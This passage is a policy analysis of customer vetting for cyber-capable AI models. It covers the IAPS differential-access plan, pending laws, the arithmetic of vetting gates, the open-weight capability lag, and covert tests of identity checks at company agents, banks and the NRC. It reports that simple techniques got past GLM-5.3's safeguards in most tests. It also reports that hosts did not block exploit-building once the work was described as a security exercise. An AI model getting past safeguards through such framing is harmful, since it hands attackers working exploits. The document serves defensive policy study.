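In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a much fuller plan called differential access, in which developers would share cyber-capable models in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. IAPS researchers thought developers paid too much attention to what an attacker could do with a new capability and rarely asked whether important defenders could use it safely. If a developer withholds a capability from everyone, defenders go without it, while attackers may still get something similar from open-weight models just behind the frontier or stolen copies of the best models.

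The plan offers developers three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | How the developer controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, including those that open-weight models already match | Potentially everyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders | Lightly, with monitoring for misuse where possible |
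| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities and some higher-risk ones | Selected defenders, such as software suppliers and security service providers | Stronger KYC and separate controls on particular capabilities |
| Deny by Default | The highest risks, such as a broad advantage in attack on the level of a nation-state | Very few defenders, or at the extreme only the developer and governments | Rigorous vetting and continuous monitoring |

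To choose between them, the developer assesses what the model can do, sets a goal (such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source software) and then ranks the defenders who could help. The ranking combines a defender's maturity, meaning its ability to use the model securely, with its criticality, meaning how much others depend on it. More capable models generally call for more mature defenders.

IAPS describes three kinds of defender that a developer should consider. Keystone defenders are both mature and critical. A Lawfare article by the same team gives Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. Low-maturity critical actors, which might include a small water utility, have trouble using or protecting a powerful model. Lower-criticality force multipliers run nothing that the public depends on directly, but their work protects others. A freelance researcher could be one, since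 one well-reported flaw can lead to a fix on millions of machines.

The water utility is the hard case because it may need help more urgently than Apple does, but its weak security makes it a risky place to put a model that can break into networks. IAPS suggests that developers offer less capable tools derived from the model, or let vetted people work in a supervised environment. In its strictest scheme, a government or other operator keeps the model and does the testing for organisations that need it. The utility would get a report on its weaknesses without having an account. Anthropic's Claude Security is based on similar reasoning, although it scans code and does not carry out attacks.

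For security researchers, IAPS proposes a Manage Access scheme called dual-use authorization. It would give many white-hat hackers, who look for flaws to get them fixed, more access to capabilities such as exploit generation so they could improve open-source software. The model's developer would manage and monitor that access through technical controls. The scheme is more generous to individuals than Anthropic's current programme, which reserves exploit development for organisations. It also depends more on monitoring, because a large group of individuals will include people whose purposes are hard to check in advance.

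IAPS had also suggested a small "rapid response force" of keystone defenders. Its researchers saw Project Glasswing as close to this, since Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation were taking part. But they compared the project to a quarantine, which gives defenders time that they still have to use. They wanted a larger effort to turn models into tools that ordinary organisations could deploy.

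IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out a plan that is addressed mainly to developers and does not depend on a legal mandate. It recommends that governments publish technical guidance on access controls and give developers incentives to put strategic defenders first. This might work well for companies that already want to run such a programme, but a developer that does not want to check its customers could ignore the guidance and turn down the incentives.

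### What lawmakers and governments have proposed

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three major AI bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison describes no duty to identify customers.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Independent organisations would verify developers' safety work. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
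- **MONITOR Act:** A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. This one is still a discussion draft.

These powers mostly concern whether a developer may release a model, not who may use it afterwards. A regulator might still use them to require customer checks, for example by approving a hacking-capable model only for vetted customers. The SAFE AI Act's government standards seem the most likely place for such a condition, because a regulator could add it without further action by Congress.

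The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered a less direct route. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it for leaving technical detail out of the law. Licensed verifiers would instead assess whether a very large developer's own framework adequately reduced catastrophic risk. If the framework relied on vetting customers, a verifier could presumably examine that vetting. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that this version would also have required large developers to disclose their beneficial owners to a federal registry. Banks make a similar check on their customers, but here it would have applied to the seller.

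The White House has concentrated on the government's own access to models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers, without obliging them, to give the government access to some new models as much as 30 days ahead of their other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. By October, some observers were calling the resulting system de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework behind it, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

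The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also from June, directs national security agencies to help willing companies vet personnel, as part of protecting advanced AI from theft, but it does not require AI companies to check their customers. It also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can cut off an AI system that national security staff depend on. For these customers, that would limit developers' usual right to withdraw access after approval.

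In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. A rule for developers alone would not cover companies that host open-weight models they did not create. But a duty to secure a system does not by itself require a company to identify its users, so a company could protect its servers well and still sell access to anyone with a credit card.

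The European Union's AI Act already binds providers of general-purpose models, including Anthropic, as Just Security observes. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to verify their customers' identities. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A developer could therefore cite its customer checks as part of its compliance, or rely on other measures if those were adequate.

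### Whether the law should require checks

Supporters of public rules object to relying on a company's goodwill. Just Security's article welcomed Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Mythos but called it alarming that no law had required this. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to let government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter is about advanced AI in general and doesn't mention customer checks, but its reasoning applies to them. A commentary in CyberScoop adds that companies have good reasons to limit their own liability and bad publicity, which is a narrower aim than protecting the country.

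The risk that one developer will neglect checks is probably a better argument for a rule than distrust of the leading developers' motives. If OpenAI and Anthropic check customers carefully but a third company with an equally capable model does not, attackers can use that company's model. The careful companies also lose customers who dislike paperwork, which gives them a reason to loosen their checks. A common minimum would remove that pressure. It would not affect a foreign developer outside the law's reach or an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded, so the benefit depends on how far ahead the regulated models are. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, has argued that attackers can do real harm with mid-tier models, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If so, even strict checks on the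 best models would leave attackers plenty of useful models that the checks don't cover.

Opponents of detailed rules can also argue that a law listing acceptable documents in 2026 could easily be out of date before it applied. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, and developers took about that long to go from a single identity document to tiered programmes. Impostors would also learn from the law exactly what to collect, although they can already learn some of this from Anthropic's published list.

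Rules could burden defenders more than attackers. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues that American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement and audit while attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules. Ondrejka also concedes that verified access would not remove the danger, since intruders steal credentials. Because Ondrejka wants government to help defenders get access, the argument is more against badly designed rules than against rules in general.

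Leaving the choice to developers has let them try different approaches. Anthropic began with a small group of hand-picked partners, while OpenAI argued in its April 2026 action plan for broader access for vetted defenders, including smaller infrastructure providers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. A single rule written that spring might have locked in one of these approaches before anyone knew which worked better. But outsiders can learn little from these experiments when the companies don't publish the results.

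Liability could push developers to check customers even without a rule on identity documents. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certifier could make customer vetting a condition of that protection and update the condition faster than Congress could change a law. Without such a condition, the scheme could weaken customer checks, because a developer that can't be sued for a customer's attack has less reason to find out who the customer is.

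A law that required a fixed list of documents would become outdated and would favour established companies, which already have those documents. A law could instead require developers of the most capable cyber models to run some form of customer check, publish their numbers of approvals, refusals and withdrawals, and let refused applicants appeal. Developers could still change their checking methods, and an honest researcher whom OpenAI refused without explanation could challenge the decision.

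## What a vetting gate can achieve in theory

Publishing the numbers of approvals and refusals would help outsiders judge a trusted-access programme, but it would not show how many attackers had got in, because a successful impostor looks like any other approved customer. A "gate" here means the checks and the refusal of everyone who fails them. Arithmetic can show what a gate of a given accuracy would do, but whether the refusals make anyone safer depends on what the refused attackers can do instead.

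### Attackers stopped and honest applicants refused

Let b be the share of applicants who intend harm, d the share of those whom the developer catches, and f the share of legitimate applicants whom it wrongly turns away. Attackers who get in then make up b(1 − d) of all applicants, and legitimate customers who get in make up (1 − b)(1 − f). Dividing the attackers by everyone admitted gives the malicious share among approved customers:

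b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% are malicious. The developer rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones. These figures are illustrative, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published real ones.

| | Applied | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Legitimate applicants | 9,900 | 8,910 | 990 |

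The malicious share falls from 1% of applicants to 0.11% of approved customers. But the developer also refuses 11 legitimate applicants for every attacker it stops, which strengthens the case for letting refused applicants appeal.

The ratio depends heavily on how rare attackers are. If one applicant in a thousand is malicious, the same gate refuses 111 legitimate applicants per attacker stopped. If one in ten is malicious, it refuses one. A developer can't control how many attackers apply, but it can try to lower f. Halving f to 5% would halve the number of legitimate applicants refused without letting in more attackers. Access tiers also reduce the harm from wrongful refusals, because a firm that fails the checks for the higher tier may still get the lower one.

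A single catch rate can hide large differences between attackers. Suppose 80 of the 100 attackers are amateurs and 20 are professionals, and the gate catches 99% of the amateurs but only 54% of the professionals. It still stops 90, but about nine of the ten who get in are professionals. The developer could truthfully report a 90% catch rate while admitting almost half of the people best able to misuse the model.

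### Repeated attempts

The table assumes that everyone applies once, but an attacker can apply again under another name. If each false application has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who applies ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With twenty applications, the chance rises to 88%. The 10% figure is also invented, though covert tests of similar checks give some idea of real pass rates.

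A developer can make the results less independent by linking applications. False applications from the same person often share details such as a payment card, a device, a face or a few sentences in the description of the work. If the developer compares new applications with those it has refused, one refusal can lead it to refuse the others. In the extreme case, it recognises all ten as the work of one applicant and makes a single decision, and the chance of success drops back to 10%. OpenAI's limit on reusing an identity document has a similar effect.

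A well-funded group can keep its false identities from being linked by using separate devices and cards, and it can apply to several developers that don't share their lists of refusals. Linking can also harm honest applicants. Two testers from the same office may share an address and an internet connection, so a developer that links applications too readily will make more false rejections.

### Four arguments for a gate

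Supporters of customer checks can make at least four separate arguments, and the strength of each depends on the attacker. An opportunist has little money or skill and uses whatever tools are at hand. A criminal group has money and skill, and can buy stolen identities. A state intelligence service can set up real companies, place people inside others, and build its own models or steal existing ones.

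**Exclusion.** Someone who fails the checks can't use the model. This reduces harm only if the developer recognises a useful share of attackers, approved accounts are used only by the people approved, and those refused have no equally good alternative. These conditions are most likely to hold for opportunists, few of whom have a convincing company or a second identity, and least likely to hold for states, which could register a company, hire certified testers and wait a year before applying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes validating know-your-customer information as a "wicked" problem, an open-ended one in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. It proposes deterring rival states and trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

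Keeping amateurs out matters more now that models can do more than speed up an expert's work. A model that breaks into a hardened network without human help, as two did in AISI's December test, could give an amateur abilities that used to take years to learn. This weakens the reasonable objection that vetting works best on the people who would do the least with the model.

Even a gate that many attackers eventually pass makes accounts more expensive. If a false application costs $500 in documents and fees, and one in ten succeeds, each approved account costs $5,000 on average. That could ruin a fraudster who makes a few dollars per victim and keeps losing accounts to bans. A ransomware gang might pay it without much thought, and a state certainly would. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker that in 2024 offered $5 million to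 $7 million for working attacks on previously unknown iPhone flaws, and buyers in that market would find the price of a false identity trivial.

Making strong models harder to get may also push criminals towards methods that need no AI. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers already choose between new exploits, known flaws, stolen passwords, insiders and tricking people. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 22% of breaches began with stolen credentials and 20% with an exploited vulnerability. A criminal who loses access to a strong model can often go back to buying passwords, so refusing an application doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. Defenders might still gain, since they have more experience with stolen passwords than with newly discovered flaws.

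Identity verification can deter misuse by making it easier to trace. A user who has shown a passport has more reason to fear the consequences of misuse than one with an anonymous account. This deterrent works only if the passport is the user's own, records connect the attack to the account, authorities are willing and able to prosecute, and the user expects all this in advance. These conditions are most likely to hold for an employee of an approved company, or an amateur who lives somewhere the police would act. Traceability is therefore most useful against insiders, whom exclusion hardly affects because their company is already approved.

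Identity verification does little to deter criminals with stolen identities, since the trail leads to the real owners, or officers of a state service, who expect their own government to protect them. Tracing any kind of attacker can also be difficult, because an exploit that someone gets from a model in March and uses from a different computer in May may carry no sign of the account that produced it. Investigators would need the developer's logs and some reason to search them, which makes data retention nearly as important as the identity check.

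**More effective bans.** A ban achieves little if the user can open another account in five minutes. Suppose a developer's monitoring has a 2% chance of catching each of an attacker's harmful requests, independently of the others. The developer would catch the attacker at about the 50th request on average, and would have a 98% chance of catching a 200-request attack before it finished. Without vetting, the attacker could open a new account and carry on. If vetting stops nine in ten false applications, the attacker would need ten applications on average to get back in. Vetting can therefore be useful even after it has wrongly admitted someone. It also gives the developer a person to call if someone else appears to be using the account.

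The main difficulty with revoking access is speed. In AISI's test, the fastest break-in took less than five and a half hours, so a developer that reviews suspicious accounts the next morning would be too late. A ban also can't undo an exploit that the model has already written. Revocation should work fairly well against a criminal group that runs long campaigns and makes thousands of requests, but badly against a state service that wants one exploit and then stops using the model.

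### What attackers can use instead

An attacker who can download an equally good model doesn't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic. The gate's value against that attacker depends on how much better the gated model is than the best model available without vetting. Suppose 60 of the 90 attackers stopped in the earlier example could do what they wanted with an open-weight model. The gate has then withheld something useful from only 30, and the developer has refused 33 legitimate applicants for each of those 30. The refused applicants also lose less, because they can use the open-weight model, as some defenders have done.

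*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models delay separately for each kind of actor. A sophisticated attacker might develop a model, steal one, train a copy on another model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. Each route has a rate at which it succeeds, and the rates add up. For example, if an attacker would take a year on average to get an approved account by deception and six months to get an adequate open-weight model, pursuing both would yield one or the other in four months on average. A perfect gate would close the first route, but it would raise the average wait only from four months to six.

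Restriction can also delay defenders. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to find a substitute for a restricted model, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Opening the model to everyone would therefore help defenders slightly more than sophisticated attackers, if both groups found it equally useful. But opportunists have almost no other way to get such a model, so release would give them nearly its full benefit.

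This is why Commey's ranking of policies depends so much on the assumed level of opportunistic misuse. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, controlled access came out best in 18% of cases, ranging from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38% where it was highest. These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey tried, not probabilities. All the alternatives also involved publishing the model's weights at some point, so the exercise doesn't show what would happen if a developer kept a model on its own servers but stopped vetting customers.

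By most estimates, open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four months to about a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On the networks, it trailed by nearly seven months, although AISI considers that comparison weaker because it used only a few networks. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

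Later work suggests that the gap has not closed any further. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier in cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average lag since January of only four months for AI capabilities in general. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, found that open-weight models took 10 to 14 months to match the first systems that could find and confirm flaws. It treats those figures as upper limits and puts the lag on benchmarks at about eight months.

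The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* found that, across 17 benchmarks of various skills, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the public tests, so the larger figure could be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

An open-weight model can trail the leading closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on turning 41 known browser flaws into working exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed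 to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker with Kimi K3 would therefore have had good reason to want an account with a leading developer.

That reason became weaker with GLM-5.3. Z.ai initially withheld the weights to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, but the model was freely available by late September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete exploits without help, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the study's simulated tests. Anthropic, which published the study, sells a competing model behind a gate, but CAISI also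 ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still falls short of the frontier. Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Closed models have meanwhile improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the hardened network that both Astra models later broke into. If open-weight models remain 6 to 7 months behind, those available in December 2026 should be roughly as capable as the closed models of May or June. The gate would then withhold something like the difference between breaking into a small, weakly defended network and breaking into a hardened one. That difference is large, but the gate would probably withhold it only for a short time.

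Opportunists may not be able to run the largest open-weight models themselves. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips. But other companies host such models and charge by use, so an opportunist may need only an account with a host that does little vetting.

IAPS's plan suggests wider access to capabilities that open-weight models match. If a developer never loosened its checks on those capabilities, it would keep refusing honest applicants even though attackers could already get the same capabilities by downloading an open-weight model.

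### Whether a short lead is enough

Even a lead of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it to fix their software before attackers got a similar model. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use that time. Its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The benefit depends on whether the defenders who get access can fix the software that matters, and whether their fixes reach users before attackers obtain a substitute.

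Commey turns the second assumption into a race. Let μ be the rate at which defenders put protection in place, so that they take 1/μ years on average. Let λ be the rate at which sophisticated attackers get an adequate substitute, and τ the number of years until the developer releases the model to everyone. The chance that a defender finishes in time is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction on the left is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if the developer never releases the model. The part on the right lowers that chance to account for the release date. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average, attackers take three months to get a substitute, and the developer waits a year before release. The defender wins only 11% of the time, and the chance would still be about 11% if the developer never released the model, because attackers get the substitute so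 soon.

Defenders who work faster do much better. If attackers needed six months on average, close to the measured lag, and the gate stayed in place indefinitely, the formula would give these results:

| Average time for a defender to deploy a fix | Chance of finishing before attackers get a substitute |
|---|---|
| One month | 86% |
| Six months | 50% |
| Two years | 20% |

A browser maker that updates its users every week could well protect them before attackers obtain and use a similar model. A water utility that replaces its control software every few years would usually be too late, however early it got the model. The six months is a rough stand-in for the time an attacker takes to obtain a model and use it, and Commey warns that the lag between two models' releases is not the same thing. Nobody has measured how long attackers take, or how long defenders typically take to protect their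 systems once they have access.

Finding more flaws doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI makes it easier to discover flaws, demonstrate them and draft patches, so the limit becomes how many people can review and ship those patches. Mozilla coped with 271 bugs that Mythos found for a single Firefox release, but a volunteer project might not. If it received 1,000 reports that took two hours each, just reading and checking them would take one person a full working year. A developer that wants its head start to help defenders should therefore pay for some of that work as well as giving out access.

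Open-source projects often publish a security fix days or weeks before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without help. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each for about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company hosting the model blocked the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

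This is a serious problem for the head-start argument, because the attacker's model doesn't have to be as good as the defender's. A defender uses a gated model to find a flaw and publishes a fix, and an attacker then uses a weaker open-weight model to work backwards from the fix. The more flaws defenders repair during their lead, the more clues they publish. But Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, and the attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and failed. Their proposed remedies, such as keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, would protect the head start without changing who gets the model.

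Events since GLM-5.3's release don't yet show how much the lead was worth. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but admitted to being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

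The month may have been quiet because the danger was always smaller than Anthropic had suggested, in which case the gate achieved little. It may also have been quiet because Glasswing's members had already fixed many of the flaws that attackers would have found first, which would mean the gate achieved a good deal. Comparing the flaws attackers have exploited since September with those Glasswing's members found over the summer would help decide between these explanations.

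## Covert tests with false companies and false identities

A gate's effectiveness also depends on how many attackers get through it. The most direct way to measure this is to submit fake applications and count the approvals. A brief search found no published test of this kind on an AI trusted-access programme, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested their own reviewers privately.

An approval email from Anthropic gives some idea of what a false applicant would face. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), sent to a successful applicant in September, the company said it had reviewed the submission's details and adjusted its safeguards to allow the uses the applicant had described. A reviewer can read such a description without confirming any of it.

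Researchers and government investigators have tested other gatekeepers: banks, the US nuclear regulator, identity-checking software and agents who sell companies. AI developers either do similar checks themselves or rely on somebody else to do them.

### Buying an anonymous company

Incorporation agents set up companies and sell them to clients, often online and within a few days. International anti-money-laundering standards require governments to be able to trace every company to its beneficial owner, so an agent should ask customers for identification. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do.

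The researchers invented 21 consultants with common names from a range of countries, including Norway and several in West Africa and Central Asia. In 2010 and 2011, these consultants emailed about 3,800 agents to ask for a company, what it would cost and which identity documents they would have to supply. They claimed to want lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality, which are common reasons for forming a company. The researchers randomly chose which agents heard from a low-risk customer and which heard from one whose nationality or message suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

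*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the 7,146 requests from that round with about 5,400 more from 2020 and 2021. The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.

| Agent's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
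| Asked for an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no photo identification | 8.7% | 10% |

A customer who wanted an untraceable company would have had to approach an average of 11 agents in the first round and 10 in the second. The researchers think this difference may be too small to rely on, because the two lists of agents differed. But a decade of new ownership rules doesn't seem to have made anonymous companies any harder to buy.

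Agents in offshore centres, which have a reputation for secrecy, were the best at asking for identification. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 of them to find one that didn't ask, compared with about 10 agents in the rich countries of the OECD. American agents ignored 78% of the first-round requests. Of their 660 replies, 274 (42%) offered a company without asking for identification.

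Many emails went unanswered, so it is hard to state a single failure rate. An agent who doesn't reply may have spotted a suspicious customer, be busy, or serve only local clients. In the first round, 9% of requests succeeded if silence counts as a rejection, and 22% if unanswered requests are excluded. Agents refused risky and ordinary customers at similar rates, so the researchers doubt that much of the silence was deliberate screening.

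An agent that offers a company by email could also change its demands before completing the sale. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, answer this objection with an earlier study in which one of them followed the process with 45 agents to the final step and bought three companies. None of the 45 changed its demands along the way.

The random assignment showed that agents hardly adjusted their checks to the customer's risk, and sometimes adjusted them in the wrong direction. In Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), agents complied less often when the customer offered to pay extra. They replied less often to customers who posed a corruption risk, but were also less likely to follow the identification rules with them.

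Allred and colleagues analysed 2,161 requests, some of which cited the international standards, the penalties for breaking them, or the idea that reputable businesspeople follow them. These reminders also had few effects overall, though agents in tax havens responded markedly. In a later survey, about 70% of firms did not know the standards existed.

A country's laws also did not reliably predict what its agents would do. International inspectors grade each country on its rules about company ownership, and those grades explained less than 4% of the variation in agents' behaviour. Findley, Gullo and colleagues used a broader index of financial regulation, which explained 17%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published requirements could be a similarly poor guide to what their reviewers do.

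The experiment tested people who sell companies, and AI developers depend on those sellers to identify their buyers. A shell company bought anonymously is on the business register and has a real legal name, address and registration number, which are the details Anthropic asks organisations for at Defense Access. A developer could verify all three and still not know who controls the company.

### What registers reveal about owners

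A developer usually could not identify a company's beneficial owner from a business register. Traditional registers record, at best, the legal owner, who may be a nominee for the person in control. Britain and the European Union promoted public registers of beneficial owners to fix this, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues found in 2022 that these registers required no proof. One entry in the British register named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain began to require identity verification for directors and controlling owners in November 2025. This should prevent joke entries, but a nominee who verifies a real identity could still be hiding somebody else.

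The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its reporting rules. A law passed in 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's financial crime office. In March 2025 the office exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they don't have to include owners who are American.

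This probably makes little direct difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Treasury's database was never public and they couldn't have used it to look up who owns a Delaware or Wyoming company. The change might matter more for Anthropic's Specialized Access, which the US government helps to review, because officials now have fewer American owners on file. For the lower tiers, a developer that wants to know who owns a company has to ask the applicant and then find a way to check the answer.

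### Risky companies and ordinary banks

Banks should vet customers more strictly than incorporation agents do, since regulators supervise banks closely and can fine them heavily. In a later study, Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up a dozen real companies around the world and sent about 5,000 banks more than 15,000 emails asking to open accounts. Some companies came from places that banks associate with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The researchers tested whether banks examined the risky ones more closely, as the rules require.

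The emails that Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent to banks for *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) were truthful, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The companies existed, the staff who wrote used their own names, and the business they described was the researchers' own consulting and grant-funded work. The team varied the company's country and the wording of the request. They also asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be very sensitive to risk.

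The banks were much less sensitive than that. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?* (2024), a summary for general readers, concludes that the rules don't work, because banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The abstract to their *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* is more cautious and probably safer to rely on. It describes banks as moderately responsive to risk but the effects as small. Many of the study's emails also went unanswered, and about 75% of the banks had ignored even a harmless enquiry that the team sent beforehand.

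The researchers suspect that banks follow scripts. Large organisations write manuals and checklists so that staff treat customers consistently, and staff who follow a checklist may not stop to think about an unusual customer. An AI developer with thousands of applications could easily develop the same habit. Anthropic does require more evidence for its higher tiers, but the bank study tested whether a reviewer looks harder at an unusual applicant than at another applicant for the same tier.

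### Invented companies and radioactive materials

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials, a gate that more closely resembles a trusted-access programme. Many businesses use small radioactive sources in equipment such as the moisture gauges on building sites. A terrorist could collect the same sources for a dirty bomb, which uses a conventional explosive to scatter radioactive material. Buyers therefore need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its role, and they must persuade an official that they are a real business with a legitimate use for the material.

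Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told the Senate how GAO investigators invented two companies. One applied to the NRC for a licence and the other to a state. Nine days later, an NRC examiner phoned the first company to ask for corrections, including a promise to bring the machines back to its office before moving them to a new site. The company had no office, but the investigators sent the promise anyway, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they had applied. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity. Two suppliers accepted the altered copy and offered to sell them machines, one with a bulk discount.

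The state's examiner also asked for corrections, but said she would visit the company's premises before granting a licence. The investigators had no premises to show her, so they withdrew.

NRC guidance at the time listed 12 checks an examiner could make, such as searching for the company online or asking the state whether it was registered. Examiners could skip any of them if they saw no reason for suspicion. That is a poor rule for catching impostors, because a well-prepared one raises no suspicion. The NRC suspended its licensing programme when it learned of the test, and issued further screening criteria within two weeks.

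By 2016 the NRC was telling officials to visit every unknown applicant before granting a licence. GAO leased empty premises for three more invented companies and did nothing to make them look like working businesses. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that the visits stopped two of the applications. The third official accepted the investigators' assurances without looking into key aspects of the business, and granted the licence. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, confirmed that GAO again altered the licence and placed orders with two companies, which could have supplied twice the authorised quantity.

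For the next test, GAO forged a licence instead of applying for one. It also set up five shell companies with websites in four states, according to the NRC. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American vendors accepted a copy of a forged licence, took payment and shipped radioactive material. Each shipment contained enough to cause permanent injury if mishandled. The investigators refused both deliveries, so the material went back to the vendors.

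Vendors selling larger quantities had to confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator, but for this quantity a copy was enough. Although no US rule required it to, a foreign vendor checked with the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state recognised the forgery, so the vendor lost the sale, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation contacted GAO. GAO recommended that the NRC make such checks compulsory immediately, but in March 2024 NRC officials still could not say when they would finish the rule.

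These results apply fairly well to the documents that AI developers collect. Anthropic's preference for evidence it can check independently guards against the weakness GAO exploited in 2022. A redacted contract or test report is more like the forged licence, because the applicant supplies it and has blacked out some details a reviewer might otherwise verify. A client reference is more useful if the reviewer finds the client's phone number independently and calls it.

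Site visits are less suited to vetting AI customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists them in its published requirements, and an honest four-person testing firm may not have an office to visit. A developer could instead interview the testers by video about a recent job. An amateur with a good cover story would struggle, but a skilled criminal might pass.

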